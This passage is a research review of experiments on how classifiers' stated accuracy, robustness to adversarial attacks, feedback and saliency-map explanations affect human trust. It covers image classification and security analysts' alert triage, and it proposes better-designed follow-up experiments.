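Users also care about what kind of mistake a model makes. Heuer and Breiter (2020), in *More Than Accuracy*, asked people with training in machine learning to review the predictions of three CIFAR-10 networks, with accuracies of 51%, 65% and 83%, and interviewed 15 of the participants. Many of the 15 equated trust with accuracy, which they commonly judged by counting errors. One engineer said that finding the first error in a system "destroyed my trust". But they also considered whether an error made sense, and mistaking a cat for a dog seemed more acceptable to them than mistaking a cat for an airplane.

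An attacker can often choose which wrong answer a model gives, so these interviews suggest that an attack could do extra damage by producing absurd answers. Lu and colleagues tested a similar idea by comparing attacks that made a bird classifier give a random wrong answer with attacks that made it give the kind of bird least similar to the one pictured, by the network's measure. They found no significant difference in trust or reliance between the groups shown each type of attack. They suspect that the network's measure of similarity doesn't match people's judgments. It may also matter that every answer was still a bird, so even the worst error was more like mistaking a cat for a dog than for an airplane. Researchers could learn more by repeating the comparison on CIFAR-10, which includes both animals and vehicles.

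Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these reactions are, and all the interviewees knew something about machine learning. A layperson might find a cat labelled as an airplane more shocking, or might see it as just another mistake.

### When the record contradicts the stated accuracy

Users often hear how accurate a model is before they try it. The figure usually comes from tests on ordinary data, so a fragile model can have a high stated accuracy and a poor record in use. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports the largest experiments on how people combine a model's stated accuracy with its record. Participants read about speed daters and predicted whether each one would want to see their date again. They then saw a model's prediction and could revise their own.

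In the first experiment, with 1,994 people, the researchers told some participants that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and told others nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same 40 predictions. Halfway through, a screen showed participants their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

Before that screen, people followed the model more often if they had been told its accuracy was high. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer. Afterwards it accounted for 1.4%, still a statistically significant effect. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

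In the second experiment, 757 people heard that the model was 60% or 90% accurate, and then saw a record of 55% or 100%. After a perfect record, the stated accuracy still affected how often people followed the model. After a record of 55%, it no longer had a significant effect (p = 0.506 for agreement and 0.515 for switching). In the third experiment, with 1,042 people, the record affected reliance whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. The stated accuracy still mattered after a poor record, perhaps because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%.

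In a later experiment, *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that a model's stated and observed accuracy both affected trust more than the model's confidence in its predictions did.

These results give some support to the view that robustness earns trust. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, people who saw a model's poor record relied on it less, even if they had heard that it was accurate. A model that kept its accuracy when conditions changed would have avoided that loss of reliance. A model that is 90% accurate in the laboratory may do much worse in use because its inputs have changed, which statisticians call covariate shift. In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin studied how people rely on models under such a shift.

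Users in these experiments saw the model's accuracy on a screen, whereas most people outside an experiment have to work it out from individual answers, some of which they can't check. A rare attack would hardly change even the displayed accuracy. If an attacker altered 1% of the pictures, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy would fall from 90.9% to 90.0%.

In Yin and colleagues' study, participants in every group agreed with the model more after seeing that it was 80% accurate, including those who had been told it was 95% accurate. If people had been comparing the record with the stated figure, that group should have relied on the model less. Comparing the model with themselves would explain the increase better, because only 3.4% of participants had done as well as the model. However, people who had been told the model was 90% accurate and then saw that it was 55% accurate did not rely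 on it significantly more, even when they had done worse than it had.

This habit could make failures under attack especially damaging to trust. The model nearly always did better than people at predicting others' romantic interest, because that task is hard. But a speed-limit sign is easy to read, so a driver who sees the car read a taped 35 as 85 will have done better than the car. These experiments can't show whether one such comparison outweighs hundreds of correct readings, because they showed people totals rather than single striking failures.

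### What feedback changes

Telling people the outcome of each decision might help them learn faster than a single summary would. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,511 people in two experiments, also using speed dating. Participants estimated the chance that a couple would want a second date, saw the estimate of a model that was about 79% accurate, and then revised their own. Some learned after each couple whether the two had gone on another date. Some also saw a bar chart explaining the model, either in general or for that couple.

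The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the model's estimate, a measure called the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{initial estimate}-\text{final estimate}}{\text{initial estimate}-\text{model's estimate}}$$

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the model's estimate of 80% and settles on 60% has a weight of 0.5, because they moved halfway to that estimate. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the model, and 1 means they adopted its estimate. A negative weight means they moved away from the model's estimate, and a weight above 1 means they moved past it.

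Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by 0.09 to 0.15, and only one of the four effects was statistically significant. This is evidence that people pay more attention to whether a model is right than to how it works. It supports the engineers' emphasis on performance, provided that users learn how well the model performs.

But feedback also made people's reactions more extreme. The share of estimates that went beyond the model's rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from the model's rose from 3% to 7%. People's predictions improved significantly in only one of the two experiments. When following the model had made participants do worse, they trusted it less on later couples and often went against its advice.

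For a model under attack, feedback would reveal errors that users might otherwise miss, which would give them a chance to see that a robust model is more reliable. It could also lead users to reject a fragile model's next answer, even though that answer would usually be right. For example, the ordinary network classifies 90.9% of undisturbed CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and a user who stopped following it after one successful attack would lose that advice.

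### Accuracy against fidelity

If users judge a model mainly by its accuracy, a good explanation shouldn't save a bad model. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied both. Participants played the part of a social media administrator looking for offensive tweets. They classified 15 tweets alone, then classified the same 15 again with a classifier's answers on the screen. The classifier was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. Some participants saw the words that had most influenced it, some saw words picked at random, and some saw no highlighting. The 286 valid responses gave these average scores on a trust questionnaire:

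| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected users' trust more than explanations did. No version of a less accurate classifier was trusted more than any version of a more accurate one. Explanations didn't raise trust in any classifier, and explanations made of random words lowered trust in the one with 76% accuracy.

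Yet the differences were modest. Without explanations, a fall in accuracy from 97% to 76% reduced trust by 0.4 points. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about half as much, so the effect of this drop on trust might be hard to detect with a questionnaire.

Users don't judge a model purely by calculating from its accuracy. Papenmeier and colleagues trained the 3% classifier on reversed labels, so a user could have been right 97% of the time by choosing the opposite of its answer. Participants rated it as much less predictable than the 97% classifier (2.1 against 3.2 without explanations), although the two were equally predictable. Jacovi and Miller's loan officer, who reverses a model's answers when it is reliably wrong, may be rare in practice.

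Participants' behaviour did not match the trust they reported in the questionnaire. When the 97%-accurate classifier was wrong about a tweet that a participant had first classified correctly, participants who saw influential words switched to its wrong answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who saw no explanation, even though the second group had reported more trust. However, a classifier this accurate makes at most about one error in 15 tweets, so each participant had very few chances to make this mistake. Papenmeier and colleagues describe the behavioural results as ambiguous.

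### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these experiments compared people's trust in two models that differed in robustness. Lu and colleagues varied which pictures they attacked, Anthis and colleagues varied the number and kind of errors, and the others varied accuracy, feedback or explanations. To find out whether users can learn that a model is robust, researchers would have to vary robustness while keeping clean accuracy the same.

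The researchers could start with the two CIFAR-10 networks and stop training the ordinary one early, when its clean accuracy reached 80.5%. Heuer and Breiter used early stopping to produce networks of different accuracy. The researchers would choose unattacked pictures on which both networks gave the same answers, so that participants' experiences differed only on attacked pictures. Each participant would use one network, without knowing which, and the researchers would set the attack rate at zero, 5% or 20%.

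If the two networks had the same clean accuracy, the robust network would on average have the better record at any attack rate above zero, but people might still not notice. Suppose a statistician kept a separate record of each network's right and wrong answers, and the ordinary network's robust accuracy stayed at 4.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the statistician would need about 330 answers from each network at an attack rate of 20%, about 4,400 at 5% and more than 100,000 at 1%. Ordinary users don't keep records like that, so at low attack rates they could learn about robustness only if the errors under attack stood out from the rest.

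The experiment should therefore also vary how easy those errors are to recognize, by showing some participants attacks on easy pictures and others attacks on difficult ones. Half of each group would learn the right answer after every decision, as participants did in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023). Everyone would then classify new, undisturbed pictures on which the two networks agreed, while the researchers recorded trust ratings, agreement and switching. Finally, the researchers would use a set of attacked pictures to test whether people who had used the fragile network had become better at rejecting its wrong answers.

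If people learn to trust a robust model by using it, those who used the robust network should trust it more than the other group trusts theirs at attack rates of 5% and 20%, and the two groups should not differ when there are no attacks. If users respond only to what they can see, the difference should appear mainly when the pictures are easy or users get feedback. If the difference appeared at 20% but not at 5%, most users would have to learn about robustness from something other than the model's answers, such as an explanation or a certificate.

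## Whether robust models give explanations that people trust more

Training a network to resist attacks changes how strongly it responds to each pixel, and a saliency map shows those responses. Explanations could therefore reveal something about a model's robustness to users who never see it attacked. If users find a robust model's maps more convincing, they may also trust the model more.

### Attacks and saliency maps use almost the same numbers

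The numbers behind the simplest saliency map, one for each pixel, are the gradient of the predicted category's score. An attacker needs a very similar list, the gradient of the loss, which gives how fast the loss grows as each pixel gets brighter. If $g_i$ is that gradient at pixel $i$, a small disturbance $\delta$ changes the loss to about

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

An attack with the fast gradient sign method that changes each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ increases the loss by about $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to pixel $i$. Adversarial training therefore pushes this sum down. A network can often do this with the least loss of accuracy by ignoring the many pixels that each help a little and keeping the few that help a lot, which leaves most of the saliency map dark.

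*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an invented task to show why ordinary training does the opposite. A classifier has to guess a label, +1 or −1, from one strong clue that equals the label 95% of the time and many weak clues that are mostly noise with a slight lean towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each with a lean of 0.03 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak clue is right about 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary classifier will use the average.

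An attacker who shifts every weak clue by 0.06 against the label reverses their average, so accuracy falls to 0.1%. The same shift is far too small to reverse the strong clue, so a classifier that uses only that clue is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that on this task any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

For classifiers this simple, the gradient is the list of weights. A map of the ordinary classifier's gradient would spread evenly over 10,000 clues, while a map of the robust one's would mark a single clue. Most people would probably find the second map easier to understand, but the robust classifier is less accurate on undisturbed inputs.

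### Maps that look like the picture

Tsipras and colleagues also plotted the gradients of real networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a selection of larger photographs. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice. Their explanation is that people also ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network that learns to ignore them becomes a little more like human vision. They judged the gradients by eye and called the experiments "only exploratory".

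Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, found a way to measure the resemblance. They define the alignment between an image $x$ and its saliency map $g$ as

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|\langle x,g\rangle|}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

where $\langle x,g\rangle$ multiplies the image and the map pixel by pixel and adds up the results, and $\lVert g\rVert$ is the length of the map, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Consider a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and answers according to whether the total is positive or negative. For this classifier, alignment is exactly equal to robustness, if robustness means the distance from the image to the nearest one that would get a different answer. Suppose an image has two pixels, with values 3 and 4. If the classifier's weights are also 3 and 4, the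 map matches the image and an attacker has to move the image a distance of 5. If the classifier uses only the first pixel, a distance of 3 is enough.

Real networks are more complicated, so Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on handwritten digits and seven on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They made some more robust than others by penalizing large gradients. On ImageNet, networks with higher median robustness had higher median alignment. On the digits, alignment rose with robustness at first and then levelled off.

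Within a single ImageNet network, however, they saw no correlation between how well an image's map was aligned and how hard the image was to attack. A user therefore can't conclude from one clear map that the network's answer for that image is safe from attack. Clear maps over many images are, at best, evidence about the network as a whole.

Etmann and colleagues also warn that alignment and interpretability can differ. The black background of a handwritten digit has the value zero, so it adds nothing to $\langle x,g\rangle$, even though a network may correctly rely on an empty area, such as the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

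Making a network more robust can eventually make its maps worse. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, divide an image into a signal, such as a bird, and a distractor, such as the sky behind it. They prove that if the distractor carries no information about the label, the best possible classifier has gradients only on the signal. Moderately robust networks come close to this because they lose sensitivity to other changes before they lose sensitivity to the bird. Networks that are too robust start to lose sensitivity to the bird as well, so they become less accurate and their gradients resemble it less.

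### The benefit depends on the explanation method

Many users see explanations that don't come directly from gradients. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on 12 ImageNet networks in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022). Five networks had ordinary training, five had adversarial training, and two were trained on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images. The researchers used boxes that people had drawn around the main objects to check whether each explanation map marked them.

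Adversarially trained networks did better with the three gradient-based methods, which included a version of SHAP (p < 0.003). The other methods, including LIME, showed no significant difference. A company that explains its image classifier with LIME may therefore give users little sign that the classifier is robust.

A map that marks the right object may still have low fidelity, since the network may have used something else. Two tests of fidelity gave opposite results. The robust networks did better on the deletion test, which blanks out the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how quickly the network's confidence falls. The ordinary networks did better on the insertion test, which adds those pixels to a blank image and measures how quickly confidence rises. Both scores depended strongly on a network's initial confidence, which was about 1.8 times lower for the robust networks.

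The two networks trained on mixed images had robust accuracies of 69% and 74% under the researchers' attack, compared with 36% for an adversarially trained network of the same design, and they kept their clean accuracy of about 77%. Despite this greater resistance, their maps were no better than those of the adversarially trained networks.

### How much a map can change

People may also judge an explanation by whether it stays the same when the picture hardly changes. Bhusal and colleagues derive a limit on how much a gradient map can change, for a network with a single layer:

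$$f(x)=H(\langle w,x\rangle)$$

The network multiplies each pixel by a weight from the list $w$, adds up the results to get a total $s=\langle w,x\rangle$, and uses a smooth function $H$ to turn the total into a score. Its gradient, and therefore its saliency map, is

$$\phi(x)=H'(s)\,w$$

where $H'$ is the slope of $H$. Now suppose that noise changes the picture from $x$ to $x'$ and the total from $s$ to $s'$. The map changes by

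$$\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert=|H'(s')-H'(s)|\;\lVert w\rVert$$

Two facts limit the right-hand side. The slope can't change faster than the greatest curvature of $H$, written $\sup|H''|$, so the difference in slopes is at most $\sup|H''|\cdot|s'-s|$. And by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total can't change by more than the length of the weights times the size of the change in the picture, so $|s'-s|\le\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$. Combining them gives

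$$\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert\;\le\;\sup|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

A small change in the picture can thus cause a large change in the map only if the score function curves sharply or the weights are large. The weights matter most, because doubling them quadruples the limit on the map's change. For example, the logistic function, a common choice that converts any total into a score between 0 and 1, has a maximum curvature of about 0.096. The map can then change by at most 0.4 times as much as the picture if the weights have length 2, and by at most 9.6 times as much if they have length 10.

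This makes it plausible that training a network to be less sensitive will also make its maps more stable, but the derivation doesn't cover adversarial training. A single layer also can't show the instability that users would notice most, which is that in a deep network the marked area can move from the bird to the sky. A single layer's map is always the same weights scaled by $H'(s)$, so it marks the same pixels in the same proportions for every picture.

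A stable explanation map also doesn't require a robust model. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) describes networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, with a penalty for maps that changed under attack. A larger penalty made the maps much more stable and had little effect on accuracy. It also made the maps of unaltered digits look better. The training didn't directly reward correct answers on attacked digits, although smoother gradients may make the networks somewhat more resistant as a side effect.

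### What adversarial training did to the maps

Bhusal and colleagues tested the idea on full networks. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra step that slightly blurs the network's internal representation of the image. For each set of images, they averaged their results over 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly. The table gives the results for the simplest kind of map on the two sets of images they later showed to people.

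| Measure | Images | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity (higher is sparser) | Clothing | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Instability relative to output (lower is steadier) | Clothing | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Fidelity (higher is better) | Clothing | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

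Sparsity is 0 if every pixel on the map has the same weight and close to 1 if one pixel has nearly all the weight. Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on both sets of smaller images, but on the larger ImageNette photographs, where it had raised robust accuracy only to 12.2%, sparsity rose only from 0.51 to 0.53.

Adversarial training had already made the maps steadier under random noise, and smoothing steadied them further. Bhusal and colleagues treat the rise in instability relative to output as a real drawback of adversarial training. That measure divides the relative change in the map by the change in the network's output scores. But the output scores of a network that resists disturbances should change less, which makes the result larger. Relative changes also look very large on pixels whose weight is close to zero, and sparse maps have many of those. The measure could therefore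 rise even if a user would see a steadier map.

The fidelity test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how much the network's performance drops. Bhusal and colleagues ran it with two kinds of map on three image datasets. Adversarial training raised fidelity in three of the six comparisons, left it unchanged in one and lowered it slightly in two. Cleaner maps therefore only sometimes reflected the network's computation more accurately.

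### Mistakes that look reasonable

Robustness could also show in the kinds of mistakes a model makes. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this with networks that read digits. They used gradient regularization, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert^2$$

The second term is the squared length of the loss gradient, weighted by $\lambda$. The network learns to give correct answers while responding only weakly to small changes.

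The researchers then altered pictures of digits until each network gave a wrong answer chosen in advance. They showed the altered pictures to 11 people and asked which two answers a reasonable classifier would be most likely to give. One network was distilled, meaning it was trained on another network's output probabilities. Other researchers had already broken this defence. The table shows how often people found each network's mistake reasonable.

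| Digits | Ordinary | Distilled | Gradient-regularized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 26% | 24% | 42% |
| House numbers | 63% | 25% | 82% |

People found the gradient-regularized network's mistakes the most reasonable, but its advantage over the ordinary network was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.08). Each percentage is based on only about 55 answers. Ross and Doshi-Velez also counted a mistake as reasonable if the person couldn't recognize any digit in the picture, so an attack that made the digit unrecognizable would raise the score.

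*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) suggests why the mistakes made more sense. When a network's gradients are small, an attacker has to change the picture more to get a wrong answer, and following those gradients makes the digit look more like a different one. One participant felt these changes were "more intentional".

This could help trust in two ways. The people Heuer and Breiter interviewed were more forgiving of mistakes that made sense. And if an attacker has to alter a picture visibly, users regain a sign that the model may be wrong, which Jacovi and Miller consider necessary for warranted trust. Neither effect is certain, because the 11 participants judged pictures and never rated their trust in a network.

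These participants did not see the mistakes of an adversarially trained network. Ross and Doshi-Velez doubted that adversarial training made networks much easier to interpret, and saw only slightly clearer gradients in theirs. Tsipras and colleagues saw a striking improvement the following year. The difference may come from the training, because Ross and Doshi-Velez used a mixture of ordinary pictures and pictures altered by a one-step attack, while Tsipras and colleagues used the stronger PGD attack. Ross later reported that the gradient-regularized networks, which made the most reasonable mistakes, lost accuracy faster than the adversarially trained ones when the attacker had full access to the network.

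### Sixty-five students rate the maps

Bhusal and colleagues ran the study closest to a direct test of robustness and trust, with 65 graduate students who all had at least a year's experience in computer vision. For each of 20 pictures of clothing, animals and vehicles, each student saw one map from each of the ordinary, adversarially trained and smoothed networks, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that the explanation gave enough information to understand the model's decision. The other was "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification."

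At the end, the students compared the three maps side by side and picked the most comprehensible.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information (average rating) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (average rating) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Picked as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Adversarial training alone raised the trust rating by about one point, from clear disagreement to the neutral middle of the scale. The method of drawing maps stayed the same, so the training caused the difference. This supports the view that robustness increases trust, even when users don't see an attack.

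But the students were rating maps. They had no record of the networks' answers to consult, never used a network to make a decision, and lost nothing if a classification was wrong. Lee and See's definition of trust requires the person to be vulnerable, so by that definition the students were not in a position to trust the networks. Their ratings show how convincing they found each map as a reason to accept one answer. A person could find a map convincing and still refuse to rely on the network when someone might be attacking it.

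The third network is evidence that appearance mattered too. Smoothing slightly reduced robust accuracy, from 67.7% to 66.8% on clothing and from 54.3% to 53.9% on CIFAR-10. Yet the students rated the smoothed maps higher on both statements and picked them twice as often. Their comments called the ordinary network's maps "too noisy" and praised the smoothed maps for matching the object. They seem to have preferred maps that looked the way they thought a good map should.

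The students trusted the adversarially trained networks more, even though adversarial training had reduced accuracy on undisturbed pictures by about ten percentage points on both sets. Someone who chose a network by these ratings would have picked the worse one unless attacks were common, and the students had no information about how common attacks were.

The published statistics also don't match the expected number of ratings. If 65 people each rate 60 maps, they produce 3,900 trust ratings. But the test of whether the three averages differ has an F statistic of 193.86 (a measure of how far apart the averages are compared with the spread within each group) and a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁹, which together fit a total of about 840 ratings. A one-point gap would be convincing with either total, but the gap of 0.06 between the two adversarially trained networks is too small to support any conclusion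 about trust.

### Why the effect may not extend beyond images

Tsipras and colleagues' explanation relies on the fact that people don't notice tiny changes to pixels. Other data may have no equivalent. Changing a pupil's record from no failed courses to one is the smallest possible change in that number, but a teacher would think it important. Training a model to ignore it would make the model less like the teacher. Engineers would have to decide separately for each kind of data which changes a sensible person would ignore.

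Many models for tables of data also have no useful gradients. XGBoost, a popular method, combines many decision trees that sort cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pupil has missed more than ten lessons. Its output jumps at each cut-off and is flat in between, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a map made from it would be blank. Users of such models usually see explanations from LIME or SHAP instead. Bhusal and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to these methods, and Cresswell warns that adversarial training can reduce the fidelity of explanations for data other than images.

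Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, recruited 30 people through their social networks and showed them an XGBoost model's predictions of school grades, from A+ to F. The model based each prediction on ten facts about the pupil, such as study time and absences, and a LIME explanation showed how much each fact affected the prediction.

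In the part of the study about stability, participants saw a pupil's record change slightly twice, with an updated explanation each time, and then predicted a grade themselves. The researchers had altered the explanations by hand so that when the record changed, the weights moved a little in the stable version and a lot in the unstable one. The model was the same in both versions, so "robustness" in the study's title means explanation stability, and the results can't show whether people trust a robust model more.

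Participants rated five statements after each task, such as "I trust the results from the ML explanation system." Their ratings did not differ significantly between stable and unstable explanations. A second measure, which Wang and colleagues call behaviour-based trust, was significantly higher for stable explanations (t = 3.842, p < 0.001).

They calculated the second measure as the share of a participant's decisions that were "appropriate". This is closer to a test score than to a measure of trust. The clerk who sorted blurred road signs scored the same with and without the classifier's help, so this kind of measure would show the same level of trust in both cases, even though the clerk never saw the classifier in one of them. To measure reliance, the researchers would have had to compare participants' answers with the model's.

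The simplest reading is that stable explanations made the task easier. A participant can learn that study time matters if it counts heavily in three explanations in a row, but not if its weight keeps changing. The ratings suggest that users could benefit in this way without trusting the system more. The evidence for this benefit is weak, though, because each person did only two tasks with stable explanations and two with unstable ones.

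The same study compared accurate explanations with inaccurate ones, as Papenmeier and colleagues had done with tweets. Neither measure showed a significant difference. If people can't tell a misleading explanation from an accurate one, they might trust a stable but wrong explanation as much as a stable and right one.

### What a decisive test needs

Bhusal and colleagues' study left out an important comparison with an ordinary network whose maps look clean. Such maps are easy to make with a standard technique that leaves the network unchanged. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, draws a map for each copy and averages the maps. Ross warns that this kind of smoothing may hide that a network is very sensitive to the background.

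A better experiment would therefore have four groups, each seeing either an ordinary or an adversarially trained network with either raw or averaged maps. Every group would see pictures that both networks classify correctly, so that differences in accuracy couldn't explain any difference in trust. The researchers would ask participants separately how convincing the map is, whether they trust this answer, and whether they would trust the network if someone were trying to fool it, which is the only one of the three questions about robustness.

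Participants would then use the network to classify new pictures for money, after a warning that someone had tampered with some of them. The researchers would count how often people switched to the network's answer when it was right and when it was wrong. Some participants should see LIME explanations, to check whether any effect disappears when the explanation doesn't use gradients. Some should also have no training in computer vision. If each person gave one trust rating, about a dozen people per group would be enough to detect a one-point gap like the one Bhusal and colleagues found between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Detecting a gap of 0.06 would take about 4,000 people per group.

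If people still trusted the adversarially trained network more after both networks' explanation maps were averaged, its explanations would contain something that smoothing can't reproduce. But if averaging raised trust in the ordinary network as much as adversarial training does, a company could get the same trust with a fragile model.

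## How explanations affect trust in security work

Security staff have more reason than most users to care about robustness, because attackers keep adapting to the detector. Many large organisations run a security operations centre, where analysts sort alerts from software that looks for malware, intrusions and malicious websites. Junior analysts see the alerts first and either dismiss them or pass them to colleagues for fuller investigation. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day per centre, of which analysts ignore 62%.

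### Analysts see false alarms but not missed attacks

A detector's accuracy is a poor guide to how much an analyst should trust its alerts, because attacks are rare. Suppose a detector checks 100,000 web domains, of which 100 are malicious. It flags 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, so its accuracy is 99%. But it raises 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alerts are real.

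Robustness is also harder to notice in security work than in the experiments with birds or road signs. When an attacker disguises a domain well enough to fool the detector, the analyst sees no alert and may find out weeks later or never. False alarms, however, appear all day. In the example, a robust detector that caught all 100 malicious domains would raise five more true alarms, but if it also wrongly flagged one more harmless domain in every hundred, it would raise 999 more false ones.

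This imbalance seems to affect which tools people choose. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners. Ten named correct classification in ordinary conditions as a factor in choosing a tool, and only four named robustness to attack. The practitioners were quick to drop a tool that raised too many false alarms. They tolerated missed attacks more, because every tool misses some and they run several together.

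The sample was small, and only two of the 18 participants were analysts, while seven were managers. Participants who didn't mention robustness may still want it. Some also thought that fooling a machine-learning detector took rare expertise, and that attackers would find hand-written detection rules easier to evade. Still, the interviews are some evidence against the view that robustness earns trust, because most participants gave other reasons for choosing a tool, even though they work against attackers for a living.

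One of those reasons was whether they could act on an alert. A manager compared machine learning to "a check engine light", which shows that something is wrong but not what to do about it. An explanation could help an analyst decide which computer to isolate or which address to block, and defend that decision to a manager if necessary.

### An experiment in which explanations lowered trust

In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) had 139 people who knew about cybersecurity work with an AI system on blocking malicious domains. The study examined how explanations affected trust, usability, perceived workload, and how well the person and the AI performed together.

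Explanations didn't raise trust. Participants reported lower trust after working with the explained system. Their workload didn't increase, but their performance didn't improve either.

Participants' comments suggest this happened because they had their own criteria for judging a domain, and seeing where the AI drew the line may have made cases look more ambiguous. For example, if an analyst judges domains by who registered them and when, an explanation showing that the model relied mainly on the number of digits in the name gives the analyst a new reason to doubt an answer that may well be right.

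Lower trust isn't necessarily bad if the detector was worse than participants had believed. But Roch and colleagues studied the effect of explanations and didn't compare detectors of different quality, so their results can't show whether trust moved closer to the level the detector's quality justified. The unchanged performance is a reason to doubt that it did, because participants should have made better decisions if they had become better at spotting the AI's mistakes without also rejecting more of its correct answers.

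### Analysts who said they would accept less accuracy

Rastogi and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about explanations. They surveyed 248 people who worked in security operations centres and interviewed 24, over three months and on four continents. They report that participants were consistently willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence.

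The evidence for this is what people said they were willing to do, since the researchers didn't give analysts a less accurate detector and record their behavior. One interviewee said that extra information that was "60%" accurate could still save time about 60% of the time. But wrong information can also waste time. At 60% accuracy, the gain disappears once a wrong explanation wastes 1.5 times as much time as a right one saves.

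Rastogi and colleagues also propose a "trust-explainability curve", which shows trust rising with a moderate amount of detail and falling with too much. To draw the curve, they sorted interview statements by how much trust and detail each expressed, converted these into scores and averaged them. The curve therefore summarizes what analysts said about explanations in general. It fits other comments in the interviews, such as one analyst's remark that lengthy explanations get ignored during triage.

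In a simulated pilot by Rastogi and colleagues, analysts sorted ten alerts with either basic explanations or ones that adapted their detail to the analyst's role and the situation. With the adaptive explanations, analysts took an average of 3.3 minutes per alert instead of 4.1, and their trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time instead of 64%. However, a model can be confident and wrong, so this doesn't show that analysts trusted it at the right moments.

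### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ most clearly in what they measured. Roch and colleagues asked people about their trust after they had used an explained system, while Rastogi and colleagues mostly asked people what they would find useful or trustworthy. People often like the idea of an explanation more than they benefit from one. In Mink and colleagues' interviews, 15 of the 18 practitioners expected that highlighting the features behind a tool's decision would help, and 14 expected that a confidence score would. But one researcher among them said a score of 72% makes security people nervous, because "you want to be right or you want to be wrong".

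The type of explanation probably matters too. Rastogi and colleagues' interviewees wanted evidence about the threat, such as a match with a known malicious domain or a link to an earlier incident. They rarely mentioned using graphs of feature weights during live work. Roch and colleagues' participants seem to have reacted to something closer to the model's own reasoning. An analyst can check independently whether a domain is known to be malicious, whereas a feature weight shows only what the model did.

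Both groups knew about security, so expertise alone can't explain the disagreement. But it may make people react more strongly to the model's reasoning. Mink and colleagues' participants said they would compare highlighted features with their own understanding of an attack, which could either build trust or expose a problem. Novices understand attacks less well, so they have much less to compare an explanation with.

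The tasks also differed. Blocking a domain is a single decision, while many of Rastogi and colleagues' interviewees had to work out whether several alerts belonged to one attack. Links to earlier incidents help more with the second task.

The best-supported reason for the difference between the two studies' results is that they measured different things. The results would be compatible even if the studies had been the same in every other way. Researchers could test the effect of explanation type directly by giving analysts identical domain alerts with feature weights, with matching threat reports, or with neither. They could ask the analysts beforehand which version they expected to trust, then compare the answers with the analysts' trust and decisions afterwards.

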